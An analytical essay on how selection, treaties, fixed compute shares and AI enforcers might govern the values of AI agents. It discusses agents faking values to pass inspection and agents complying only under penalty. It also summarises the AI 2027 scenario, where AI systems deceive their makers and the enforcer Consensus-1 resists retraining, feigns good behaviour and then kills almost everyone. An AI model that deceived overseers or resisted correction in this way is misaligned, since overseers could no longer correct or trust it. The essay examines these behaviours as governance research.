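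The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson criticized this whole approach because evolution also produced the signals that give away people's feelings, such as tightened lips, and animals often mimic each other's signals. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) responds with a model in which preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Agents can give up some fitness to become more sophisticated, which gives them some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated partner. A successful deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If no deception occurs, both agents see each other's preferences perfectly.

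In a broad class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, efficient behaviour is stable only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no greater than the effective cost of deception. This is the cost of the extra sophistication divided by the chance that it deceives the least sophisticated agents. If agents can choose among several levels of sophistication, the lowest effective cost applies. With the payoffs above, the gain is 5 − 3 = 2. Deception that costs 0.5 and works a fifth of the time has an effective cost of 2.5, so cooperation is stable. If it works half the time, the effective cost is 1 and deceivers can invade.

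In that case, no stable state exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population might cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates, and periods when agents differ in sophistication and cooperation breaks down.

Even stable cooperation has a weakness in this model. If everyone cooperates, sophistication brings no benefit, so all the agents end up at the lowest level. That is fine while deception remains difficult, but AI agents' abilities improve quickly, and a population that had never needed to detect deception would be vulnerable if deception suddenly became easy.

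Cooperation also depends on agents seeing each other's preferences perfectly when nobody is deceiving them. When Heller and Mohlin let agents sometimes fail to see a partner's preferences, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was no longer stable, however great the burden of deception. This result is compatible with the 63 per cent threshold, which covers only ordinary defectors. Heller and Mohlin's test is stricter because the population must withstand newcomers with any preferences, including groups of several types at once, so 63 per cent is best treated as a minimum. Cooperation that fails the stricter test may still disappear slowly or not at all, and Heller and Mohlin suggest that such cases may need models that follow the population over time.

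### What both models leave out

The agents in these models do not look ahead. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they define alignment by agents' behaviour, not their internal objectives, and that more capable systems might anticipate selection and deliberately adapt to it. Their compliant agents keep complying after the penalties end and lose ground only because others grow faster. A real agent might comply only because of the penalties and stop as soon as they ended, so compliance that erodes over decades in the model could end in a day.

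Both kinds of model also omit developers. In these models, an agent of an unsuccessful type leaves fewer copies, but a developer whose agent failed an inspection would probably retrain it until it passed. The result would then depend on whether training more easily produces good values or the appearance of them, which growth rates don't measure.

The costs and error rates are also fixed, although both would change as AI systems and inspection tools improved. Nobody has measured what display or compliance costs an AI agent, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The models of preferences are even further from practice. Their agents usually meet in random pairs to play a single game, and their actions affect no third party, so the models cannot represent values such as concern for people outside the bargain.

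Finally, neither kind of model includes rival governments. Lo and Zhao apply the same penalty to every agent that fails inspection, but members might enforce a treaty unequally, and some countries might not join. In their example, with a penalty of 0.3, a compliant agent leaves 0.873 copies for every copy left by a self-directed agent in a country with no penalties. If the two groups start at equal size, the self-directed agents outnumber the compliant ones by about 15 to 1 after 20 periods, even though the penalty is well within the range that favours compliance wherever the treaty applies.

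## Could a treaty limit selection itself instead of inspecting values?

In Lo and Zhao's model, a treaty fails if inspectors misjudge too many agents. A treaty might avoid the need to judge agents by limiting their growth instead. Selection spreads hidden values only if they help the agents that hold them grow, and growth uses computing power, energy and territory, which governments can measure. If no type of agent could outgrow the others, selection would not change the mix of values, even if nobody knew what the mix was.

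The simplest rule would set the share of the world's computing power that each bloc (a country or alliance that enforces its own laws) may hold. Blocs could also use taxes and subsidies to change which types of agent prosper, as Bostrom proposed, or limit how agents copy and modify themselves.

### What fixed shares would prevent

The Price equation helps to show how much selection fixed shares would remove. George Price derived it while checking a theory of how altruism evolves, but it is abstract enough to cover nonbiological evolution too, as *The Price Equation* (2015) points out. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, discusses a version that divides selection into two parts:

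average growth × change in share = selection between groups + selection within groups

In a simple example, two blocs are the same size and all their agents use the same amount of computing power. Restrained agents make up 80 per cent of Bloc A and 20 per cent of Bloc B. Each period, restrained agents multiply by 1.08 and the others by 1.10, so Bloc A grows by a factor of 1.084 and Bloc B by 1.096, for an average of 1.09.

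Selection between the blocs is the covariance between a bloc's growth and its restrained share. Bloc A's share is 0.3 above the average and its growth is 0.006 below it. Bloc B is the reverse, so the covariance is −0.3 × 0.006 = −0.0018. Within a bloc, the covariance is the restrained share times the unrestrained share times the gap in growth. This is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.02) = −0.0032 in both blocs. Therefore

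change in share = (−0.0018 − 0.0032) / 1.09 ≈ −0.0046

and the restrained share of all agents falls from 50 to about 49.54 per cent. Selection between the blocs causes 36 per cent of this fall, and a treaty that kept the blocs equal in size would remove it. The other 64 per cent happens inside the blocs and would continue.

With fixed shares, restrained agents would make up 21 per cent of the total after 100 periods, instead of 14 per cent. But fixed shares alone never delay the decline by more than about 41 periods.

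They do better when agents with similar values are in the same bloc. The table shows how the two parts of selection vary with the mix in two equal blocs.

| Restrained agents in each bloc | Selection between blocs | Selection within blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% and 20% | 36% | 64% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 36% |
| 100% and 0% | 100% | 0% |

Smaller units would help for the same reason. If every agent had its own fixed share, none could outgrow another, but agents also couldn't earn more by doing better work.

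Lehtonen warns that the between-group part of the equation may not reflect any real competition between groups. Good eyesight helps individuals, so groups with more sharp-sighted members do better on average, and the equation counts this as selection between groups. The 36 per cent figure is similar, since Bloc A grows more slowly only because it has more slow-growing agents. The figure leaves out how governments react to falling behind. Bostrom expected them to abandon their restrained agents, which fixed shares might also prevent.

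### Who would act inside each bloc?

Each bloc's government would have to deal with selection inside its own borders. It could do this with its existing courts, police and tax collectors, without a ruler above the blocs. Bostrom argues that banning agents from outsourcing their mental functions to outside modules would be wasteful, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to do a job. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise the minds he wants to protect, so that agents still outsource the tasks where it helps most. He would not try to make every part of the economy favour those minds, because many of their competitors are harmless and some could increase the resources available to everyone.

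Suppose Bloc A transfers about 1.5 per cent of its unrestrained agents' resources to its restrained agents each period, so that both types grow by 8.4 per cent and its mix of agents stays the same. Without fixed shares, Bloc A would hold 22 per cent of the world's resources after 100 periods, compared with 28 per cent if it had not intervened. Bostrom thinks a local power cannot control selection because intervening reduces its share of resources in this way. Fixed shares would prevent that loss and keep Bloc A's share at half.

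The table gives the restrained share of all agents after 100 periods.

| Who makes these transfers | Shares not fixed | Shares fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bloc | 14% | 21% |
| Only Bloc A | 20% | 42% |
| Both blocs | 35% | 50% |

If only Bloc A makes transfers, restrained agents stay above 40 per cent of the total indefinitely when shares are fixed, but eventually dwindle to almost nothing when they are not.

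These figures assume that a government can tell the two types apart, which again requires inspection. A levy on growth would avoid this. If a government took everything an agent gained beyond 8 per cent a period, neither type could outgrow the other, and tax collectors would need to see only the agents' accounts. If it took half of the excess, a population that began evenly mixed would be 28 per cent restrained after 100 periods, instead of 14 per cent without the levy. But the levy would also fall on agents that grow quickly because they are good at something useful, and it would give agents a reason to hide their growth.

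A government has less reason to tolerate unrestrained agents once its share of computing power is fixed, because their growth can no longer increase that share. It may still want them if they get more work out of the same chips, since that would make its bloc richer and perhaps better armed, and so strengthen its position when the shares are renegotiated.

A fixed share could even increase the pressure on restrained agents. Fishing crews under a quota sometimes throw back their less valuable fish, because officials usually count the catch at the dock and the best fish earn more. A bloc with a fixed number of chips has a similar reason to shut down the agents that earn least, which could be the restrained ones.

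### Limits on copying and modification

The Price equation also has a term for differences between parents and offspring. For AI agents, these differences include faulty copies and changes through retraining and learning. Fixed shares would not prevent them, and they can matter as much as selection. Suppose that each period 1 per cent of restrained agents' successors in the two blocs turn out unrestrained, and none change the other way. The restrained share then falls by a further 0.5 percentage points in the first period, slightly more than the 0.46 points it loses to selection.

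A treaty could allow only exact copies of registered agents. Inspectors could check this with cryptographic fingerprints, without knowing what the agents value. But an agent that learns on the job would soon stop matching its registered version. Bostrom suggests safety pacts for agents that want to change without losing their values. An agent would authorise a copy of itself, or others it trusts, to reverse any change the original would not have approved. As with checks on successors, only agents that cared about keeping their values would make such a pact.

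Limits on the number of copies would protect subsidies. Bostrom points out that a guaranteed income program for uploads would quickly go bankrupt if they could copy themselves freely. A subsidy paid per agent would also reward any unrestrained agent that could pass for a restrained one, since each of its copies would collect the subsidy too. A government could instead give each owner a fixed allowance of computing power to divide among the copies it owns.

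Inspectors could estimate the number of copies from the computing power the copies use, but the estimate would go out of date as better software let more copies run on each chip.

### Can the users of a resource police their own shares?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources themselves, including the fishing community of Alanya, Assadi's example of coordination without a ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes how about 100 fishers there competed for the best spots in the early 1970s, sometimes violently. They spent more than a decade refining their lottery and daily rotation by trial and error. They spaced the spots so that one net would not block the next, and reversed the rotation each January, when the fish reversed their migration.

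A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot was sure to arrive early and catch any intruder. The others supported him because they wanted the same protection when they had a good spot. They dealt with the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, shows why a lottery may need something like this rotation. Suppose a good spot is worth 14 to a single boat and a poor one 6, and two boats at the same spot split its value. A boat assigned to the poor spot for the whole season would get 7 instead of 6 by intruding on the good one. If the boats take turns, each averages 10. Blocs with small fixed shares of computing power would be similarly tempted to cheat, and data centres are harder to rotate than fishing boats.

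Ostrom's argument for self-policing is partly about information. In one of her examples, two herders sharing a meadow each gain 1 by overgrazing. A government agency fines overgrazers 2 but sometimes makes mistakes. By the earlier deterrence condition, the fine deters overgrazing only if the agency judges correctly more than 75 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, both herders overgraze and end up worse off than with no agency. Herders who watch each other every day may make fewer mistakes than the agency.

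Experiments support her. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom describes laboratory groups of eight people who shared a resource. Those who could not communicate overused it more than standard theory predicts. Groups that talked and chose to set up their own fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum after fines. In Colombia, villagers who were under a rule imposed from outside, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, took more from a simulated forest than villagers who had no rule but could talk to each other.

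Alanya is weaker evidence for a treaty on growth than it may seem. Its rules divided up fishing spots but did not limit how much anyone caught. The agreement also had no legal force, according to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file updated in November 2025. Its contributors found no information on how the system fared later. And the fishers lived under a Turkish state that could have stepped in if a dispute became a feud, whereas blocs would have no authority above them.

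Ostrom also lists features that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. Over 100 studies have examined how well these features explain success and failure, and two-thirds support them. Several would work less well with AI agents. One is a clear boundary between legitimate users and everyone else, which is hard to maintain when a user can copy itself overnight. Another is that penalties start very low and rise with repeated violations. If agents doubled every three days, a violator given a month's warning could grow a thousandfold before the first serious penalty.

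Most of the agents' users and owners might also live far from the data centres, and rules that took ten years to refine could be obsolete long before they were finished. Ostrom limited her study to renewable resources within one country, shared by 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on them. A few governments sharing a limit on chips would be a small enough group, but they could not watch each other as easily as fishers in neighbouring boats can.

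### What fishing quotas fail to control

A cap on computing power limits an input to growth, much as some fisheries limit days at sea or the number of boats. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) found over-exploitation in 41 per cent of fish stocks under such limits, compared with 13 per cent under fleet-wide quotas and 9 per cent where individual fishers or groups held shares of the quota. AI developers can respond to a limit on chips by getting more growth from each chip, just as fishers with limited days at sea can catch more each day.

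This suggests a treaty should limit growth itself where it can, for example by counting running copies as well as chips. But fisheries differ in many ways besides their rules, which may explain part of the gap. Melnychuk and colleagues also found no evidence that either kind of quota increased the amount of fish in the sea.

Even a quota that works does not control which fish survive. *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod* (Han, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 years of heavy fishing. The length that the cod approach as they age fell by 48 per cent between 1996 and 2019, and the paper reports genetic changes that point to evolution. In Malawi's Lake Malombe, a heavily fished species now matures at a much smaller size than it did 50 years ago. *Recent Polygenic Adaptation in Heavily Fished Malawi Cichlids* reports widespread genetic signs of selection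 there, but the study could not fully separate the effects of fishing from those of the lake itself.

If a treaty only counted chips, a change in agents' values could go unnoticed, just as someone who only weighed the catch could miss that fishing was unintentionally breeding smaller fish. Improvements in quality would also go uncounted. After navies limited battleships, they kept competing by building better cruisers. Similarly, if unrestrained agents became twice as persuasive or inventive on the same hardware, their influence would grow while every bloc's share of chips stayed fixed.

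### Outsiders and unclaimed territory

Governments can disagree about how to share a resource even when they can all count it. In 2014, Iceland set its own mackerel quota of 147,547 tonnes (IceNews, *Iceland sets mackerel quota*, 2014). Ten years later, Norway, the Faroe Islands and the United Kingdom agreed on mackerel quotas (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024), but other fishing nations were not part of the deal.

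Russia gave itself a mackerel quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, nearly five times its 2004 quota. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) puts this at 22.5 per cent of the total allowable catch, which implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes, whereas scientists had advised just over 174,000. In August, the members of a regional fisheries commission capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred their own ships from refuelling Russian boats that exceed it. A treaty on computing power could similarly deny chips and maintenance to countries that refuse to join, but this would do little against a country that makes its own chips.

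The mackerel stock has survived without a full agreement. The spawning stock is back above the precautionary limit, and scientists have doubled the recommended catch to just under 352,000 tonnes (Jonassen 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). British fishers and processors welcomed the increase but still want a wider agreement (Strong 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

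AI agents would leave less time to recover from a failed agreement. If a treaty's members hold their growth to 3 per cent a period, an outsider that starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows by 10 per cent a period will overtake their combined resources in about 70 periods.

Resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space, cause a related problem. A treaty could divide them in advance, but its members would have to enforce the division before the fastest colonisers arrived.

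Expanding into space would not remove the need for limits on copying either. Bostrom notes that even expansion at the speed of light would add resources much more slowly than unrestricted copying would add agents. If the number of agents grew by 10 per cent per period, they would use up a tenfold increase in territory in about 24 periods.

### The cost of holding growth back

Fixed shares do not have to stop growth, but someone has to give something up to keep them fixed. In the first example, if the treaty held Bloc B to Bloc A's growth rate, the two blocs together would have about 43 per cent less after 100 periods than they would have had without a treaty. The loss might include medicines or housing.

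The blocs could avoid this loss if Bloc B grew freely and transferred resources to Bloc A, starting at about half a per cent of what it owned each period. The world as a whole would lose less, but Bloc B would have to compensate its rival for its rival's slower growth. Bloc B might refuse, especially if most of its agents were unrestrained and its government did not see the loss of restraint as a problem.

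## Could AI systems be built to keep and enforce the treaty?

Fixed shares of computing power last only while governments respect them, and a government that changes its mind can order its agents to hide chips or copy themselves in secret. Some researchers propose building the agreement into the AI systems, so that such orders would fail. An agent keeps a treaty if it refuses to break it, whoever gives the order, and polices the treaty if it also stops others from breaking it. Policing other agents' values is harder still, because the agent would have to find out what those values are.

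### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. It extends an earlier proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues for agents that obey domestic law. If a treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids and a general ordered one, the agent would refuse and could suggest a lawful alternative.

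An agent built on today's reasoning models could do this by working through a series of steps before it accepts a goal or acts on it:

1. It looks for anything in the plan that the treaty might forbid.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources, such as a tribunal's rulings, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates the chance that the plan is a breach and compares this with the risk the treaty allows.
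5. It refuses if the chance is too high, and otherwise goes ahead.

The permitted risk of a breach has to be low, because an agent that made 500 borderline decisions a year, each with a 1 per cent risk, would commit about five breaches a year. A full legal analysis of every step would also be expensive. The paper suggests that agents could usually rely on rules of thumb, reuse one another's stored reasoning, or ask specialised legal agents.

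Governments might want agents that follow treaties because agents loyal only to their government would make its promises less credible. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution. A purely loyal agent would do none of these things. It might break a treaty without orders because the breach would help its government, and a rival could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered it. *Treaty-Following AI* calls these loyal agents henchmen, and cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

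A treaty's text limits which goals a treaty-following agent will accept and how it will pursue them, even if the agent neither respects the treaty nor fears punishment. This is a narrow disposition, and the agent's other values could be anything. Treaty-following agents would not have changed the outcome in the first example, where restrained agents lost ground although nobody broke the treaty.

Treaty-following agents would be more useful for a treaty that limited growth or copying, because they would refuse to help their governments cheat. But legal checks use computing power, and agents lose an opportunity each time they refuse. If this slowed treaty-following agents by one percentage point a period, other agents would displace them just as quickly as unrestrained agents displaced restrained ones. The paper mainly considers agents that governments deploy. It suggests a treaty could also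 require governments to regulate private agents or to have treaty-following agents monitor them.

### Who decides what the text means?

By default, agents would interpret the treaty using the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter reads a treaty's words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still obscure or the result absurd, the interpreter may turn to records of the negotiations.

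Stating the treaty's purpose is important because no list of forbidden acts can be complete. A treaty might forbid agents to copy themselves but not mention training a nearly identical successor. If the text explained that the aim was to limit growth, an agent could recognise that training the successor would be a breach. A statement of purpose can therefore cover some unlisted acts, but it does not cover unlisted values, because an agent can use the purpose to work out what it may do without caring about the purpose itself.

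Teams of agents could also exploit gaps in a treaty's text. If they divide a task, each agent may conclude that its own step is lawful and that another agent is responsible for any breach.

Parties may disagree about the text even without such tricks. Government lawyers often choose the most favourable reading they can defend, and governments would probably want their agents to do the same. Someone could also tamper with the evidence. Studies in 2025 found that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, was producing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A government could mislead agents in the same way by flooding the internet with false accounts of how countries apply a treaty, unless the agents accepted only authenticated records.

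*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents' decisions might count as evidence of how the parties apply the treaty. Each agent could make hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, and this record might keep interpretation steady or let it drift. Suppose a treaty allows "a reasonable number" of copies, which agents first take to mean 100. If each ruling goes 1 per cent further than the one before, the limit reaches about 270 after 100 rulings. If each ruling instead goes 1 per cent beyond the original reading, the limit never exceeds 101.

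The parties could give final authority to a human tribunal that rules on both real and hypothetical incidents. Agents could then follow its rulings or predict them. The tribunal's views might drift too, and governments might leave the treaty if the rulings moved too far from what they had agreed. But a tribunal that could never change its mind would limit agents to what the drafters foresaw.

AI systems already produce competent legal arguments. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written pleadings in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest, and the judges gave them average to superior scores. However, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe the method for identifying a rule of customary law and then fail to use it. The treaty's parties might have to settle for testing whether an agent reaches acceptable conclusions, without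 knowing how it reaches them.

### Are the agents deployed the agents agreed?

Even an ideal agent can't help enforce a treaty if a government deploys a different one. Inspectors could compare the weights of models running in data centres with an approved version, or monitor energy use for signs of computation that an agent's written reasoning doesn't account for. All agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgements with an independent agent's.

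Comparing weights avoids the need to inspect values, but the parties would still need hardware that accurately reported which file was running. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a proposed AI treaty, cites an estimate that it would take about four years to produce chips that inspectors could monitor securely. It gives one to two years as a hopeful estimate for refitting existing chips, if governments were already tracking them.

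A match also doesn't show whether other agents are running elsewhere. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that governments would struggle to hide large data centres, but they could run forbidden agents through private companies. New versions of an agent might also not follow the treaty. The treaty could require agents that help design their successors to make them treaty-following too. The agents doing this work might then need extensive access to government systems, which would be dangerous if any of them were misaligned.

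### Consensus-1

Treaty-following agents would all follow the same treaty, but each country could still design its own. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, goes further and describes a jointly designed enforcer. In both of its endings, American and Chinese AI systems together design Consensus-1, a new system meant to carry out an agreement between the two countries.

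In the ending where development slows down, the American system is safe but the Chinese one is not. Consensus-1's overriding task is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. In the ending where the race continues, Consensus-1 carries out a bargain between two AI systems that have both deceived their makers, while people believe its goal is for both countries to flourish. It kills almost everyone in 2030.

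The countries replace their old systems with Consensus-1 gradually, under international monitoring. A country that backs out halfway has to fight the part of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1, as well as everything its rival has. If the two sides are equally strong and each has replaced a share p, the strength of the side that backs out, relative to what it faces, is

(1 − p) / (1 + p)

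This is 1 at the start, 0.54 when each side has replaced 30 per cent, and about 0.05 at 90 per cent. Secret cheating also becomes harder, because a country's own systems would search for its hidden data centres. The penalty in the deterrence condition would then come from within the cheating country. The early stages are the most dangerous, since a country that backs out then has lost little.

*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, finds the cooperation between the two systems implausible because one is much more powerful and negotiation is difficult. It also expects several American companies to remain serious competitors, which would add parties to any bargain. It argues that an AI might hesitate to build a successor without strong guarantees that the successor would be aligned, because the AI would face the same alignment problem people face now.

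Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend neither ending. In July 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Is one design easier to verify?

The main attraction of a shared design is that the parties could inspect one system thoroughly instead of every system in the world. Take ten powers whose separate designs each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw that inspectors miss. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one design has one is

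1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

With a shared design the chance is 5 per cent, or less if the ten powers pool their inspectors. This helps against value drift, because a single unrestrained design could spread at the expense of the other nine.

But if the shared design is flawed, every copy has the flaw, and no party has a different system to resist it with. The chance that ten separate designs are all flawed would be only about one in ten trillion if their flaws were independent, though developers use similar methods, so the true figure would be higher. A shared design therefore makes gradual drift less likely but total failure more likely.

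Much of the reduction in inspection work also depends on every power using the design. For most agents, inspectors would only have to check for a match with the approved version, but they would have to study any agents that the treaty allowed to differ from it.

### Storing an agreed set of values

An enforcer would have to keep its purpose for as long as the treaty lasted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to pursue them competently, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

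The proposal is to store a whole mind, not just a text, so that an institution could consult it. With only a text, such as the Bible, nobody can ask its writers what they would have thought of a new technology. The stored mind might be an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders, or a computer emulation of a founder's brain.

Exact storage is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a single digit has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, and the computer uses whatever most of its five copies contain. The chance that at least three copies are wrong is about

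10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, instead of one in 100 for a single copy. More copies reduce it further, and keeping them in distant places protects them from local disasters.

Error correction cannot stop an agent's values from changing as it learns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest referring important decisions to the stored mind in its original state. The institution would start several copies, give each the facts in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions and vote. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and the institution could regularly reset agents to a tested state. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe option. In the earlier example of drifting rulings, the stored mind could supply the original reading each time.

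Voting removes only independent mistakes. If nine copies of an AI system each judge a case wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time. But if the mistake comes from something all nine share, they will all make it, and the vote won't correct it.

These precautions cost money, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say an institution could afford them because it would not have to compete. Their argument covers an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and arm, and that could then ban any AI that threatened it. Among rivals of similar strength, a party that kept resetting and retesting its agents might fall behind one that didn't. The three researchers are also less sure that the institution could eliminate every source of drift than that it could store its values or defend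 itself.

### Binding oneself to an alliance

Bostrom suggested that advanced agents might verifiably bind themselves to an alliance. People cannot prove that they will keep a promise, but an AI might let its partners examine its design and then change itself so that it could not betray them. Verified commitments could let agents judge their partners correctly nearly 100 per cent of the time, far above the 63 per cent that conditional cooperators needed in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

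Such an alliance would not need a central designer, and agents that refused to bind themselves would lose partners. But members would need to verify each other's commitments, which is the same difficulty that inspectors of values face. They would also bind themselves only to what the alliance required, which might not include concern for outsiders.

### Which proposals police values?

The table compares the proposals. All of them involve agents that keep an agreement, but none includes a way to police the values of every agent in the world.

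| Proposal | Keeps the agreement | Polices what others do | Polices what others value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following agents | Yes | If governments assign them to monitor others | No |
| Consensus-1 | Yes, if its makers succeed | Yes | Not as described |
| Long-lasting institution | Yes | Yes | Only among its own AI systems |
| Binding alliance | Yes | Possibly | Only as far as members bind their own values |

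In a comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader suggests that Consensus-1 might, for example, stop one AI from using more than 25 per cent of the resources in space and another from using more than 50 per cent, and use robots to enforce property rights. These are fixed shares with a dependable enforcer, so selection would still continue inside each share.

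Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly expect that a dominant institution would mainly have to stop others from gaining military power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It probably would not need to control ideas, since loyal AI systems would do all the work it depended on. The institution's values could then last for millions of years even if everyone else's changed.

A dependable enforcer could still make indirect remedies work better. For example, it could collect the same levy on growth in every country, so that no country fell behind the others because of it.

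### Who checks the enforcer?

An AI enforcer with hidden aims would be worse than no enforcer, and audits of AI values still make too many mistakes to rule out such aims. Ordinary treaties can survive an inspection that misses cheating, because the parties can respond when they discover it later. But if Consensus-1 resisted retraining so that it could continue its task, the parties could not correct a mistake in its values even after discovering it.

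Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more hopeful about verification, partly because they have a less powerful system in mind. They think human-level AI would be enough to run their institution. Testers at least as capable as the system could notice any clue that gave a test away, and so design tests the system could not recognise. The testers could also read its internal computations. Consensus-1 is far more capable than any person, so human testers would not have this advantage. In the disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, people monitor the AI with a system that the AI itself has largely designed.

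A trial period might help. The founders could set up the institution to last a few decades and extend its powers as they learned to trust it. This would expose clumsy mistakes, but it would be less effective against an enforcer that was waiting for the trial to end, as Consensus-1 does when it behaves well for months before attacking.

### Preserving the founders' mistakes

An AI that faithfully enforced the treaty could still do great harm if the treaty's founders were wrong, as founders in 1700 would have been about slavery. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. But they also think some stability may be necessary to stop anyone else from locking in bad values later. *Iterate the Game* proposes physical enforcement to keep future dealings voluntary. It raises the same worry about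 its own plan and considers leaving such arrangements to future intelligences.

The methods for detecting drift make this problem worse, because they also detect moral progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count it as a warning sign if an earlier version of a mind hears a fair summary of its successor's views and is sure that the successor has broken a rule the earlier version never wanted broken. A slaveholder from 1700 might well react to abolition this way.

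They suggest making an institution resistant to every change except those from sources its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Whether this worked for a treaty among AI agents would depend largely on who could vote. If every agent had a vote, the types that copied themselves fastest would gain a larger share of the votes. In the first example, unrestrained agents would hold 72 per cent of the votes after 100 periods, enough to amend the treaty if amendments required a two-thirds majority. The parties could avoid this by giving votes only to people, or a fixed number to each country, provided that the agents could not manipulate the voters.

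## Would a single ruler do better?

The difficulties with treaties are a reason to prefer a single ruler only if a ruler would avoid them. A singleton in Bostrom's sense, with one decision-maker at the top, could be a world government or an AI system that nobody can resist. It would have more power than any party to a treaty, but it would still have to infer agents' values from their behavior, and judging from history, its power could make this harder.

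### What people hide from a strong state

In September 1977 the CIA concluded that Iran was stable and its Shah secure. Sixteen months later he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran explains such surprises by preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view that differs from the one you privately hold. People gain from siding with the majority but dislike misrepresenting themselves. Let x be a person's private opposition to the government, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people they expect to oppose it openly. In a simple case of Kuran's model, open opposition is worth S + x to that person, and open support is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). The person therefore opposes the government openly if

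S + x > 1

Suppose x is 0.8 for everyone. If people expect no open opposition, they all support the government in public. If some event convinces them that more than a fifth of the population will oppose it, they all switch, so the government would see unanimous support until just before it lost all of it.

Kuran applied the theory to the revolutions of 1989 in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that East Europeans had misled even one another about how many of them wanted change.

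A ruler who only wants obedience may not mind hidden opposition. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) points out that people who censor themselves to avoid punishment give the authorities a form of control. But a ruler trying to stop value drift needs to know whether agents would behave the same way without the threat of punishment.

Better surveillance may not solve this. Eddie Yang, a researcher at Purdue University, tested AI censorship on 10 million Chinese social media posts, using a real company's model for detecting politically sensitive content, according to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, because frightened people write less that is useful for training it. More data did not easily fix the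 problem, but the existence of freer countries helped. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise suggests that censors could learn from posts on X or Facebook, within limits. A world ruler would have no freer countries to learn from.

A single ruler could examine AI agents far more closely than the Shah could examine Iranians, by seizing their weights and running copies in staged situations. But agents could still display values they did not have, and Lo and Zhao's limits on penalties apply however many enforcers there are. A ruler could close off the places where agents escape inspection, but that would not help in Lo and Zhao's example, because agents already lose less by faking values than by escaping inspection.

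### What a ruler would gain

A single ruler would have no outside rivals to benefit from its restrictions. It could impose the same penalty everywhere, so unrestrained agents in one country could not outgrow compliant ones in another.

A treaty could do this too if every serious competitor joined and stayed. Assadi discusses a proposal that countries deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and lose the money if they break it. In the deterrence model, the penalty for breaking a treaty with two years left could be no more than 8, but deterrence required a penalty above 11.2 even with the best inspections. A deposit of 4 would raise the penalty to 12. However, somebody would have to hold the money and decide when to keep it, and a deposit would do little to deter a government that expected to dominate the world by cheating.

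Military secrets would also obstruct inspections less, since a world ruler would have no foreign enemies to learn them. (Regions that might rebel would still have secrets to keep from it.)

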